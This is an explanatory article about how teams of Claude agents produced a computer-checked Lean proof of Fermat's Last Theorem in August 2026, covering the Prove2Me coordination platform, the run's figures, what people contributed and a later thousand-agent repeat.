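# Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence of how long AI agents can work on their own

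## What did Claude do, and why was it expected to take years?

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Between August 7 and August 17, 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a version of that proof so that a computer could check every step. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results until a task is done. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the result on September 4 as the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work, had set out only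 to see whether Claude could make progress on the problem.

The result contains no new mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London number theorist who leads the human effort at the same task, was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right. He wrote on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, but a great deal about what machines can now formalize. The run is also unusual evidence of how long AI agents can work on their own. They kept a huge task with interdependent parts going for eleven days with little human direction, and a program could check at the end whether they had succeeded. The strength of this evidence depends on what the task involved and how hard it looked beforehand.

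### Checking a proof in Lean

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Referees spend months filling in those steps, and sometimes they find a gap they can't fill. Wiles first presented his proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it.

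Formalization takes the skipping away: someone rewrites the proof so that a computer can check every step. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed doing this for Wiles's proof about a decade after it appeared. The agents wrote theirs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Here is a step that any human reader would pass over, the fact that if a whole number k is not odd, then k + 1 is:

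```
example (k : Nat) (h : ¬ k % 2 = 1) : (k + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  omega
```

The first line is the statement. The expression `k % 2` means the remainder when k is divided by 2, and `h` names the assumption that this remainder is not 1. The second line is the proof. The command `omega` searches for arguments about whole-number arithmetic and, if it succeeds, produces a full chain of logical steps. Lean then passes that chain to its kernel, the small core of the program that accepts or rejects each proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether the chain came from `omega`, a language model or a person.

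In Lean, every chain of proof ends in axioms. Lean's language reference builds the odd-number fact into a small function, which depends on all three of the standard axioms that mathematicians use in Lean. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty, and the rule that a statement is either true or false follows from it. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The Fermat proof uses these three axioms and no others.

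Anyone can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. This is useful in a long project because a team can settle on a statement and build on it before proving it. But `sorry` invokes a special axiom which, according to Lean's reference, "can be used to prove anything", so a single one left in the finished proof would leave the theorem unproved.

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it allows 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error would come to light only when somebody tried to prove the statement and could not. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a person can inspect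 it. The thousands of definitions underneath a long proof are harder to inspect, and most of the difficulty of this task lay in them.

A Lean project can draw on Mathlib, the community library of mathematics formalized in Lean, which human experts review line by line. The project must build anything Mathlib lacks.

### The proof in outline

Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for the odd primes. Fermat's own methods settle exponent 4. According to Anthropic's technical account of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents followed Wiles and Taylor's argument as presented in a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor.

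The proof assumes that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has a solution and uses it to build the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which belongs to a family called elliptic curves. Certain points on the curve carry a pattern of symmetries, the "mod p representation", and Mazur's theorem shows that this pattern does not break up into simpler ones. The long middle part of the proof shows that the Frey curve is modular, meaning that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with many symmetries. This part starts at the prime 3, where the Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies a modular form that matches the curve's mod 3 pattern. If the mod 3 pattern is too degenerate for this, Wiles's 3–5 switch moves the argument to the prime 5. Modularity lifting then extends the match from one prime's pattern to the entire curve. This step is known as R = T because it shows that a ring R, which describes all the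 permitted extensions of the pattern, is the same as a ring T, which describes those that come from modular forms. Modular forms have a level, a whole number that roughly measures their complexity. In the last step, Ribet's level-lowering theorem shows that the Frey curve's mod p pattern must come from a form of weight 2 (the kind that goes with elliptic curves) and level 2. No suitable form exists at that level, so the solution cannot exist.

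The agents proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the special cases that this argument needs. Buzzard reads the Mazur part as covering exponents of 17 and above. The smaller primes are all "regular", a class for which Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the nineteenth century and whose first exception is 37. Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) had already formalized that case in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. The agents built on their work and took the opening reduction from Buzzard's project, adapting 106 files from the two. Those files are a small share of the repository's 60,474, but the agents started with a route that people had already planned and an opening that was partly formalized.

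### The human baseline

Wiles's paper and its companion by Taylor and Wiles come to around 150 pages and rely on decades of earlier work. In his April 8 talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) estimated that the full proof runs to 2,000 to 3,000 pages. When he wrote his grant proposal in 2023, a typical formalization project covered a few hundred pages at most and had several authors. One of the best known, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, checked a single recent theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze and took roughly eighteen months of sustained community work, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

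So Buzzard promised only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results that mathematicians already had by the 1980s. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave him about £1 million to do this over five years, from October 2024 to September 2029. The task is like formalizing the papers of Wiles and Taylor while assuming the results they cite. The plan for the first phase, called a blueprint, runs to 86 pages and follows a more modern route than the 1995 proof. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's own description, credits the modern route almost entirely to Taylor, in discussion with Buzzard.

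Comparing eleven days with five years is therefore misleading in both directions. The agents proved more than Buzzard had promised, since they assumed no results from the 1980s without proving them. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, in a form other people can use, and to write a document in which readers can explore the modern proof. The agents did neither, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will.

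Buzzard's expectations that spring are a better measure of how surprising the run was, because AI was already formalizing serious mathematics. In March 2026 the company Math Inc had used AI to formalize the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, which apparently took a week and 200,000 lines of Lean. A team at Meta had used 13,000 Claude agents to formalize a 700-page textbook of algebraic combinatorics, also in about a week, at a cost of $100,000. In his April talk, Buzzard reasoned that if 700 pages take a week, he could leave Fermat alone until 2028 and then have the machines finish it in a week.

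Buzzard did not believe it, because the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs harder definitions than earlier targets did. Companies had picked targets whose definitions were already in Mathlib or could be written in a line or two. The major formalizations that people had done by hand, such as the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, also involved long proofs about objects that a first-year student can understand. Schoolchildren can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its proof uses many objects, such as automorphic forms and Shimura varieties, that Mathlib did not contain and that experts would need to plan carefully to define. Buzzard had tried an AI on one of them, Hilbert modular forms. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, by which time he thought it would be easier to do the job himself. He challenged the AI formalizers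 to start with Mazur's theorem, whose proof fills a 150-page paper from 1977. He could not "really see a path" to formalizing all of Fermat by 2029, though he added that AI optimists would say it would take less than a year.

The optimists were right, as the agents finished a little over four months after the talk, with months to spare. On their fifth day, they proved the part of Mazur's theorem that they needed. They had to construct much of what Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and their Jacobians, Hecke algebras and Néron models. Buzzard was right that missing definitions were the obstacle, but he misjudged how soon agents could write them, at least in versions good enough for one proof. Definitions that other mathematicians would want to build on are harder to write, and the restricted versions in this proof do not show whether agents can write them.

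### The figures

Each agent ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and contact with other agents. The harness combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform where the agents divided and tracked the proof. The model was general-purpose, not specially designed for proving theorems. Anthropic measures the effort in output tokens, the pieces of text a model writes, each usually a short word or part of a longer one.

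| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Dates of the run | August 7 to 17, 2026 |
| Theorems proved on the platform | about 30,300 |
| Theorems the final proof uses | 29,511 |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Size relative to Mathlib | five to six times |
| Output tokens | about six billion |
| Model | an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |

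Published accounts differ slightly on some of these figures. The two theorem counts differ because about 800 of the proved statements aren't part of the final argument. Neither count includes about 533,000 small supporting lemmas inside the individual proof files. Buzzard counted 13.4 million lines when he compiled the code, and a later assessment written by Claude gives 13.5 million. Mathlib had 2.25 million lines in April, after eight and a half years of work, so 13 million lines is a little under six times its size. Anthropic's announcement gives the ratio as "over 5x". This ratio compares only length, because Mathlib's contributors try to prove each result once, in general form, and the agents weren't trying to do that.

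Six billion tokens is about 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof, or about 460 for each line. A line of Lean contains a few dozen tokens at most, so most of what the agents wrote must have been reasoning, messages to one another and attempts they threw away.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web estimated $300,000, based on Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million output tokens. That estimate is rough at best, because Anthropic presumably ran its own model for less than the public price, and the figure excludes the text the agents read, which customers also pay for and which can far exceed the text agents write in long runs.

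## How did dozens of agents share one proof for eleven days?

Anthropic reports that several of Claude's early attempts failed. The agents had some success, but they quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, adds that they duplicated work. Code from these attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, or about a third of the size of Mathlib.

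The eleven days do not include the earlier failed attempts. Anthropic's timeline and its hourly count of proved theorems both begin in the early hours of August 7, when the agents started work on Prove2Me. The figure of six billion output tokens also seems to cover only the team that succeeded. The whole effort took longer than eleven days, but neither the timeline nor the announcement gives the length or cost of the failed attempts. The agents also did not fix their teamwork themselves, since people moved the work to a new platform.

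*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a separate Anthropic paper, suggests why the teamwork broke down. It describes agents as working together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggling as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Dozens of agents working on one proof for days are peers of this kind. On Prove2Me, though, an agent needs very little from its peers, because the input is an exact statement and the output is an accepted proof.

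### Why a large Lean project is hard to share

A Lean project is a set of files that import one another. Agents can divide the work by outlining the proof, putting `sorry` in the gaps, and each filling some of them, but Chen and colleagues, who designed Prove2Me, give two reasons why this breaks down as a project grows. Whenever a file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof changed and the statement stayed the same. Agents who edit the same files also interfere with one another.

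Earlier teams of agents, including Meta's, handled the second problem with Git, the standard system for managing shared code. Each agent worked on its own copy and then asked to merge its changes into the main version. A person or a coordinating agent had to review and merge these requests, and in the largest projects the queue of requests became the bottleneck.

The Fermat proof would have made both problems severe. Buzzard reports on Xena that the finished code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. According to Claude's assessment, a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on that many cores. About 45 such builds would fit in eleven days, while the agents were proving about two theorems a minute.

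### Cards and sketches

Prove2Me avoids most of this by storing each theorem's statement apart from its proof. The unit of work is a card, which holds one statement and, once the platform has accepted one, a proof. An agent that posts a card supplies a description in ordinary language, a list of the definitions and Mathlib files the statement needs, and the statement itself in Lean, ending in `sorry`. A card for the small fact about odd numbers from the previous section would contain this:

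```
theorem odd_next (k : Nat) (h : ¬ k % 2 = 1) : (k + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The platform accepts the card if the statement compiles. Any agent can then submit a separate file with a proof, which must always carry the name `solution`:

```
theorem solution (k : Nat) (h : ¬ k % 2 = 1) : (k + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  omega
```

Prove2Me uses Lean's types to check whether the second file proves the first. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of the number 3 is `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. So the platform compiles the submission, checks that its type matches the card's statement exactly, and rejects it if it contains `sorry` or any new axiom. An agent can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation.

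Most theorems are too hard to prove in one file. For these, an agent can submit a proof that imports other cards, including cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Despite its name, it is a complete Lean proof that the parent statement follows from the imported statements, which become its children. Any agent can then try to prove each child. The links between parents and children form the dependency graph. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that any agent in the Fermat run could split a statement, and the others could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on.

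An agent working on a child never has to download or compile the parent. This is safe because nobody can edit a statement or a sketch after submitting it. If a sketch derives a theorem from four children today, it will still do so when the last child is proved next week. But this also means agents can't correct a faulty statement in place. They have to post a new card and then a new sketch that uses it. One agent's note from the ninth day mentions cards labelled "E1 ed.3" and "P2 v6", evidently a third edition and a sixth version.

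The ordinary-language descriptions make the cards searchable. Prove2Me instructs agents to search before they post, and to add a new statement only if there is no existing theorem to reuse. It gives contributors credit when other proofs import their statements. Agents must also attach an explanation to each proof, and they can post progress and lessons in a discussion channel.

Search finds only statements that have cards, so it misses the 533,000 small lemmas inside the Fermat proof files. Agents often wrote the same lemma more than once, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

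When agents split up a proof, two of them may formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that neither can use the other's result, or one may post a subtly wrong statement that spoils everything built on it. Prove2Me usually addresses this with a list of milestones, which are important intermediate results that each have one agreed statement. On the public platform, a person must confirm every milestone, along with the main goal and its definitions, before agents start work. In the Fermat run, people wrote only the one-line goal, and the agents wrote and reviewed the other statements. Anthropic describes its harness as "based on" Prove2Me, so other details may have differed from the published design.

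### A small example

Fermat's Last Theorem itself can show how the cards work, in a much simplified form. Call the theorem T. An agent posts a sketch that derives T from three statements:

- **A:** Every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.
- **B:** The theorem holds for exponent 4.
- **C:** The theorem holds for every exponent that is an odd prime.

Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. By A, n is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime p. If n = 4m, then aᵐ, bᵐ and cᵐ solve the equation for exponent 4, which B rules out. If n = pm, they solve it for exponent p, which C rules out. Lean can check this sketch before anyone has proved A, B or C.

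C is still far too hard for one file, so another agent splits it in two. C1 says that if there were a solution for an odd prime exponent, its Frey curve would not be modular. C2 says that the curve would be modular. The two together make a solution impossible, which proves C. (In the real proof, the smaller primes need separate treatment.)

| Stage | What the agents do | Cards ready to work on | Cards marked proved |
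|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post T | T | none |
| 2 | Post a sketch of T from A, B and C | A, B, C | none |
| 3 | Prove A; post a sketch of C from C1 and C2 | B, C1, C2 | A |
| 4 | Prove B and C1 | C2 | A, B, C1 |
| 5 | Prove C2 | none | all six |

At stage 3, three agents can work at once, and the one proving B does not need to know what a Frey curve is. At stage 5, an agent proves only C2. The platform then finds that both of C's children are proved and automatically marks C. That completes T's children, so it marks T as well, with no more Lean needed.

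Sometimes a child turns out to be false. This happened when agents formalized the Sensitivity Conjecture, which the mathematician Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture is about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes. One agent posted a sketch that relied on a card called `gotsman_linial`, which a second agent disproved. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch. The agents had to replace one sketch, but their work on other branches was unaffected.

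### Memory outside the agents

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. An agent that works for days has to summarise or drop much of what it did earlier, and errors get into what it keeps. No agent could have read all 13 million lines of Lean at once. The early attempts suggest what happens when agents try to keep track of such a project on their own.

The graph lets an agent find out which cards are open, read one of them with the definitions it uses, search for theorems that might help, and start work. If the agent loses its notes, the card stays in the same state for the next agent. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful against "memory degradation", as well as for letting agents work in parallel.

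At the end of the run, for example, one agent still had Fermat's Last Theorem down as open four minutes after the platform had marked it as proved, because the agent was relying on an earlier pass over the cards. When it noticed that the last step below the theorem now read "Proved", it reminded itself, "Don't jump to conclusions," and decided to query both cards directly. Its outdated information did no damage because the authoritative record was kept outside its memory.

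The project lasted eleven days, but the graph divided it into about 30,000 pieces, each with its own check. Each piece took about 200,000 output tokens on average, which is a long job for a model but far less than eleven days' work. The run is therefore better evidence of what a team of agents can do with a reliable shared record than of a single agent's ability to follow one train of thought for eleven days.

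The agents still had to choose the pieces. Lean can check that three children imply their parent, but not whether they are any easier to prove. Choosing a useful split takes some understanding of the surrounding argument, and here the agents had to look well beyond a single card.

### How much credit the platform deserves

Chen and colleagues report four other projects that small groups completed on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026. They compare these with the algebraic combinatorics textbook that Meta's team had formalized. They count 30,000 agents for the textbook, many more than the 13,000 in the account above.

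| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook (not on Prove2Me) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Exact matrix completion, a research paper | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem, in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

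Six agents produced more Lean than Meta's 30,000, apparently for a fraction of the money, though the costs were calculated differently. Meta's figure is an estimate at per-token prices, while the others assume a flat subscription of about $200 a month for each person involved. The projects also differ in difficulty, and Meta used Claude Opus 4.5, while the Prove2Me groups mostly used newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues call the results case studies and say that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models. That would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness, which they leave to future work.

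Anthropic's researchers also ran their own small trial. Using three personal Claude Max subscriptions, agents that worked together entirely through Prove2Me took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This suggests that the method doesn't need a company's computing budget, but this trial had no comparison group either.

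The Fermat attempts come closer to the missing experiment, since they failed with one harness and succeeded with another. But Anthropic does not say whether the model stayed the same between attempts, and the successful team could draw on code from the failures. DAPLab concludes that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves", but this evidence is too weak to support that claim, and the laboratory is judging its own platform. Martin describes the later thousand-agent repeat, which succeeded without Prove2Me, using a newer model and an ordinary shared database. Both successful teams had a common record that every agent could consult, which probably mattered more than the platform that held it.

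### How the agents divided the work

Anthropic's announcement gives the size of the team only as "dozens", which works out to hundreds of theorems per agent. The agents wrote statements, reviewed one another's and proved them, and the same agent might do all three. They kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take. People occasionally commented on priorities.

Excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning and updates show them passing work to one another. At noon on the tenth day, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part of the proof, labeled "weeks". The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, with a 7,300-line proof that the platform accepted on the first try. It explained that a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise".

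That evening, an agent reported that it had replaced one hard statement about modular curves with an algebraic version instead of spending the night on the original. It had expected another statement to be a fairly large job, but a reviewing agent pointed out that that statement would follow in a few lines from two lemmas the team had already proved. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they are examples of good teamwork but can't show how common it was.

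The agents' estimates were often far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. By mid-afternoon the estimate had dropped to between a few days and a week, and the agents finished at about 9:40 that evening. They estimated that Ribet's level-lowering theorem would take "months", but they finished it within the eleven days. One likely reason is that the agents had learned from human writing how long such work takes people.

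They sometimes made the opposite mistake and underestimated the work. On the fourth day, an agent checked a lemma that another had labelled "days" and found that its proof relied on level lowering, one of the hardest parts of the project. The agent worked out that there was a shortcut for the Frey curve, but not for the more general curves that the lemma covered as written. A wrong estimate matters in a shared project even when the lemma is true, because another agent may use it to decide what to do next.

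### The eleven days

The agents began on a Friday, and later that day Fermat's Last Theorem took its place at the top of the graph. Anthropic's timeline gives these counts and results:

| Day | Main results | Theorems proved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 7) | Existence of the special primes used in the Taylor–Wiles argument | |
| 2 | 3–5 switch; one case of Mazur's torsion theorem (points of order 19) | about 2,100 |
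| 5 | The case of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs | |
| 6 | | more than 10,000 |
| 7 | Rewiring of the graph | |
| 8 | Central step of Ribet's argument | |
| 9 | All sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence in place, with one result beneath them still open | |
| 11 (August 17) | Langlands–Tunnell at 11:05 am; Fermat's Last Theorem at 10:00 pm | about 30,300 |

The agents proved about 1,000 theorems a day at the start and roughly 4,000 a day after the sixth day. As the graph grows, it has more open cards, so more agents can work without waiting for one another, and they can reuse every theorem already proved. The daily count is an uneven measure of progress because the agents decided how finely to split each theorem. Proving 4,000 theorems on one day may represent no more mathematics than proving 1,000 on another.

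On the seventh day, the running total of proved statements in Anthropic's chart drops. The chart counts only statements that the final theorem depends on, and some proved statements no longer counted after the agents rewired the dependency graph. Anthropic says no work was lost. It does not say why the agents rewired the graph, but a card can have more than one proof, and switching to a different proof of a theorem would have this effect.

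The agents finished the largest theorems last, because each depended on many smaller results that had to be proved first. On the ninth day, the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which connects modular forms to the arithmetic of curves, was still waiting for such results. By then the agents had proved thousands of statements, but not Ribet's theorem, modularity lifting or Fermat's Last Theorem. They could retry a card as often as they liked and look for another route if they got stuck, but a single statement that they could neither prove nor avoid would have left Fermat's Last Theorem unproved.

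On the morning of the eleventh day, an agent completed the last piece of the Langlands–Tunnell argument, and the platform marked that theorem as proved at 11:05. Ribet's level lowering and the modularity lifting step stayed open until the evening. Just after 10:00 pm, the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement, and within seconds the proved status spread up through both steps to the card at the top. Within two minutes, four agents had seen that the theorem was marked as proved, and one decided to check the status again before posting. The platform had now accepted a proof for every card, but it had checked the proofs one at a time, and nobody had yet compiled them all together.

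## How much did the agents do without people?

Anthropic's September announcement describes Claude as working "largely autonomously" over the eleven days. In November, after the company had repeated the proof with a thousand agents, Martin wrote that the August run relied on Prove2Me and on "direction from a researcher". The two descriptions are compatible, but each suited the news at the time, which in September was that Claude had finished the proof at all and in November was that a newer model could do it with less help. Neither phrase gives much detail about what people did, so the rest of this section covers their contributions one at a time.

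### What people did in August

| Contribution | What people did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Peng decided to try Claude on Fermat's Last Theorem | before the run |
| Replacing the failed harness | The team moved the agents to Prove2Me | before the run |
| Writing the goal | One line of Lean, stating the theorem | day 1 |
| Supplying computing power | Enough for dozens of agents and six billion output tokens | throughout |
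| Setting priorities | Occasional short instructions from Peng | during the run |
| Encouragement | Occasional messages | during the run |
| Reviewing | A remark on how the agents had proved their part of Mazur's theorem | by day 6 |
| Checking the result | Recompiling the whole proof outside the platform | after the run |

Changing the harness was probably the most important of these, but "largely autonomously over 11 days" leaves it out because it happened before the 11 days began. Someone had to notice that the early teams were failing, work out that the problem was how the agents shared their work, and have a better system ready, which Peng had already designed.

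According to Anthropic, the only mathematical input from people during the run was occasional high-level instructions from Peng. The announcement quotes two: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The Jacobian of a curve is a geometric object, usually of higher dimension, that encodes much of the curve's arithmetic and whose points can be added together. Building it "as a scheme" means building it in the general language of modern algebraic geometry, which lets mathematicians study it modulo each prime. Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both rely heavily on the Jacobians of modular curves, which Mathlib lacked. The agents could not finish a large part of the graph until they had built this object, so Peng's instruction identified a bottleneck but did not tell them how to build the Jacobian.

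Advice like this is more useful in a graph with thousands of cards than in a small project, because Lean can check a proof but can't identify which open statement matters most. Giving the advice doesn't seem to have required a specialist, though, since Chen and colleagues list Peng under Columbia's Graduate School of Business.

The instruction about Mazur's theorem has no date, but the agents were treating the theorem as a target on the fifth day. When the platform marked one of the theorem's main ingredients as proved that evening, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another, and one called it "the milestone the whole day was about". We can't tell from one run whether they would have made this progress as quickly without the instruction.

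At least one person was also reading the mathematics closely. Mazur wrote two papers relevant to the Frey curve, one from 1977 about points of finite order on elliptic curves and one from 1978 about maps between them. A human reviewer remarked that the agents had not followed the 1978 argument, which by the agents' account is the one people usually cite. At 2:51 am on the sixth day, an agent reread the finished statements and concluded that the reviewer was right and that the proof followed the 1977 paper. The agents had finished this part of the proof about five hours earlier, and after the remark they changed only their description of it.

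The team could follow the run because the agents wrote updates in ordinary prose. One update on the last morning begins, "One correction I owe you". That night, 25 minutes after the platform accepted the last proof, someone asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent planned a careful reply of at most six lines, with "no jargon". In these exchanges, the agents are explaining their work to people. But Anthropic published selected passages rather than a full log, and the only indication of how often people stepped in is the word "occasionally", which could mean ten short instructions or a hundred.

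### What the agents inherited

People had done a great deal of the work long before August. The 154-page exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor sets out the argument in order, with the hypotheses each theorem needs. Wiles lost a year when an essential step turned out not to work, and a plan this good removes that danger. The agents sometimes got a statement wrong, but a correct version was known to exist.

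They still had to supply far more detail than the exposition gives. On the fifth day, for example, an agent was checking the Taylor–Wiles step, which needs a certain algebraic obstruction to vanish. The agent remembered that the prime 5 requires special care but not why. It tried to recall the relevant passages in Wiles, in Taylor and Wiles, and in the exposition, complete with half-remembered lemma numbers, and eventually worked out the reason for itself. The obstruction could survive only if a particular group of symmetries had a quotient that is cyclic of order 4. In the troublesome cases that group is a copy of either all the permutations of five objects or just the even ones. Neither has such a quotient, so the prime 5 does no harm here. (Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in these passages.)

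In another passage, from earlier that day, an agent left its planned route. It needed to classify line bundles, a kind of geometric object, on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. Its first approach got stuck, so it switched to a theorem by John Milnor about gluing algebraic structures, which reduced the problem to choosing one nonzero number for each gluing point. The agent took this step without copying it from the exposition, though it already knew the theorem from elsewhere.

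These passages suggest that people helped Claude most through the decades of writing on the subject that it had learned from. Claude could recognise a situation, recall roughly what experts do about it and fill in the rest. A person with years of training in number theory works in much the same way, so the work can still be called independent. But Claude's reliance on this knowledge means that the run is evidence about working through mathematics that experts already understand.

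The agents also built on existing code. Everything they wrote depends on Mathlib, and the 106 files they adapted from the two human projects matter more than their number suggests. According to Claude's assessment, as quoted by Anthropic, the agents partly adapted their treatment of deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching from the Imperial College project. Deformation rings are the rings R in R = T, and patching is the technique that proves R and T are equal. People had therefore already written some of the Lean for the proof's central argument, as well as for its opening.

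The agents still did a lot on their own. They wrote all the new Lean except the one-line goal, and they made most of the small decisions about what was worth their time. For example, in the early hours of the ninth day, one agent had to show that the size of a finite group divides a certain number. It found an attractive argument, in which the group moves the zeros of a function around a circle in sets the same size as the group, and checked that the argument still works when zeros are repeated. Then it saw that the team had no theorem for counting those zeros, judged the idea "too heavy" and went back to its original plan.

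"Largely autonomously" is a fair description of the mathematical work between August 7 and August 17. It doesn't cover the choice of problem, the route, the system the agents worked in, or the decision to change that system after they failed. It is also unclear whether the agents would have finished without Peng's instructions.

### The thousand-agent repeat

Anthropic ran the repeat partly to test whether agents could reproduce the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Martin, Peng and three other colleagues describe it as a "toy experiment". It used 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

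Each agent had its own small virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib. It worked on its own Git branch and asked to merge finished work into a shared main branch, where an automatic grader checked the proofs. The agents ran in sandboxes with no internet access, and Anthropic monitored what they did.

Martin's team used an ordinary Postgres database in place of Prove2Me's graph. Agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The team chose a database partly because Claude can already use SQL, the language for working with one, and partly because a database can handle a thousand agents writing at once. It does this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim the same task at the same moment, the database can accept one claim and reject the other.

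Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them to the helpers, who were to ask it about anything they did not understand. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic messages that gave the time remaining and urged it to carry on, or about one every hour and a half if they were evenly spaced. In August, people had provided this encouragement. Automating it removed the need for a person, but it is unclear whether the lead would have kept going for the whole run without it.

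The agents also received some mathematics:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description: Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the definitions that the 60 statements use
- 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved

Press coverage has sometimes left this out. *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the agents had no mathematical reference material and invented their own way of coordinating. Martin's list contradicts the first claim. The second is partly right, since the agents decided what to put in the database and how to use it, but Anthropic gave them the database and the hierarchy.

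The team finished in 28.7 hours. Martin reports that it used one third as many output tokens as the August team and produced a proof one seventh as long. The table shows the approximate totals.

| | August run | Thousand-agent repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | Postgres database and Git |
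| Direction during the run | occasional instructions from people | 19 automatic reminders |
| Time | eleven days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | a little under 2 million |

The repeat took about one ninth of the time because the agents wrote about a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast. The team produced about 70 million tokens an hour, compared with about 23 million in August. The repeat used a thousand agents, probably more than ten times as many as in August, so a threefold gain in tokens per hour is modest. Many of the helpers must have spent much of the run waiting, perhaps for Lean to compile or for the lead to assign them work.

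The shorter proof is in some ways the more impressive result. August's proof was nearly six times the size of Mathlib, while this one is slightly smaller than Mathlib was in April. Generated boilerplate accounts for only about 2.5 million of the 11 million lines removed. Another part of the reduction probably comes from sharing lemmas on a common main branch, where every agent can use them. Prove2Me keeps the proofs of different cards apart, so agents there often wrote the same small lemma again. The repeat used more output tokens for each line of finished proof, about 1,000 against 460 in August. If the new proof's line count excludes the 47 lemmas and everything they depend on, some of the reduction comes from that exclusion.

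### What the repeat says about Prove2Me and the researcher

The thousand agents finished the proof using Git, so Prove2Me was evidently not essential, at least for this model with this plan. Chen and colleagues had designed Prove2Me to avoid the merge queues and constant recompiling that slow down large Lean projects in Git. A much smaller proof, or a separate machine for each agent, would have eased both problems.

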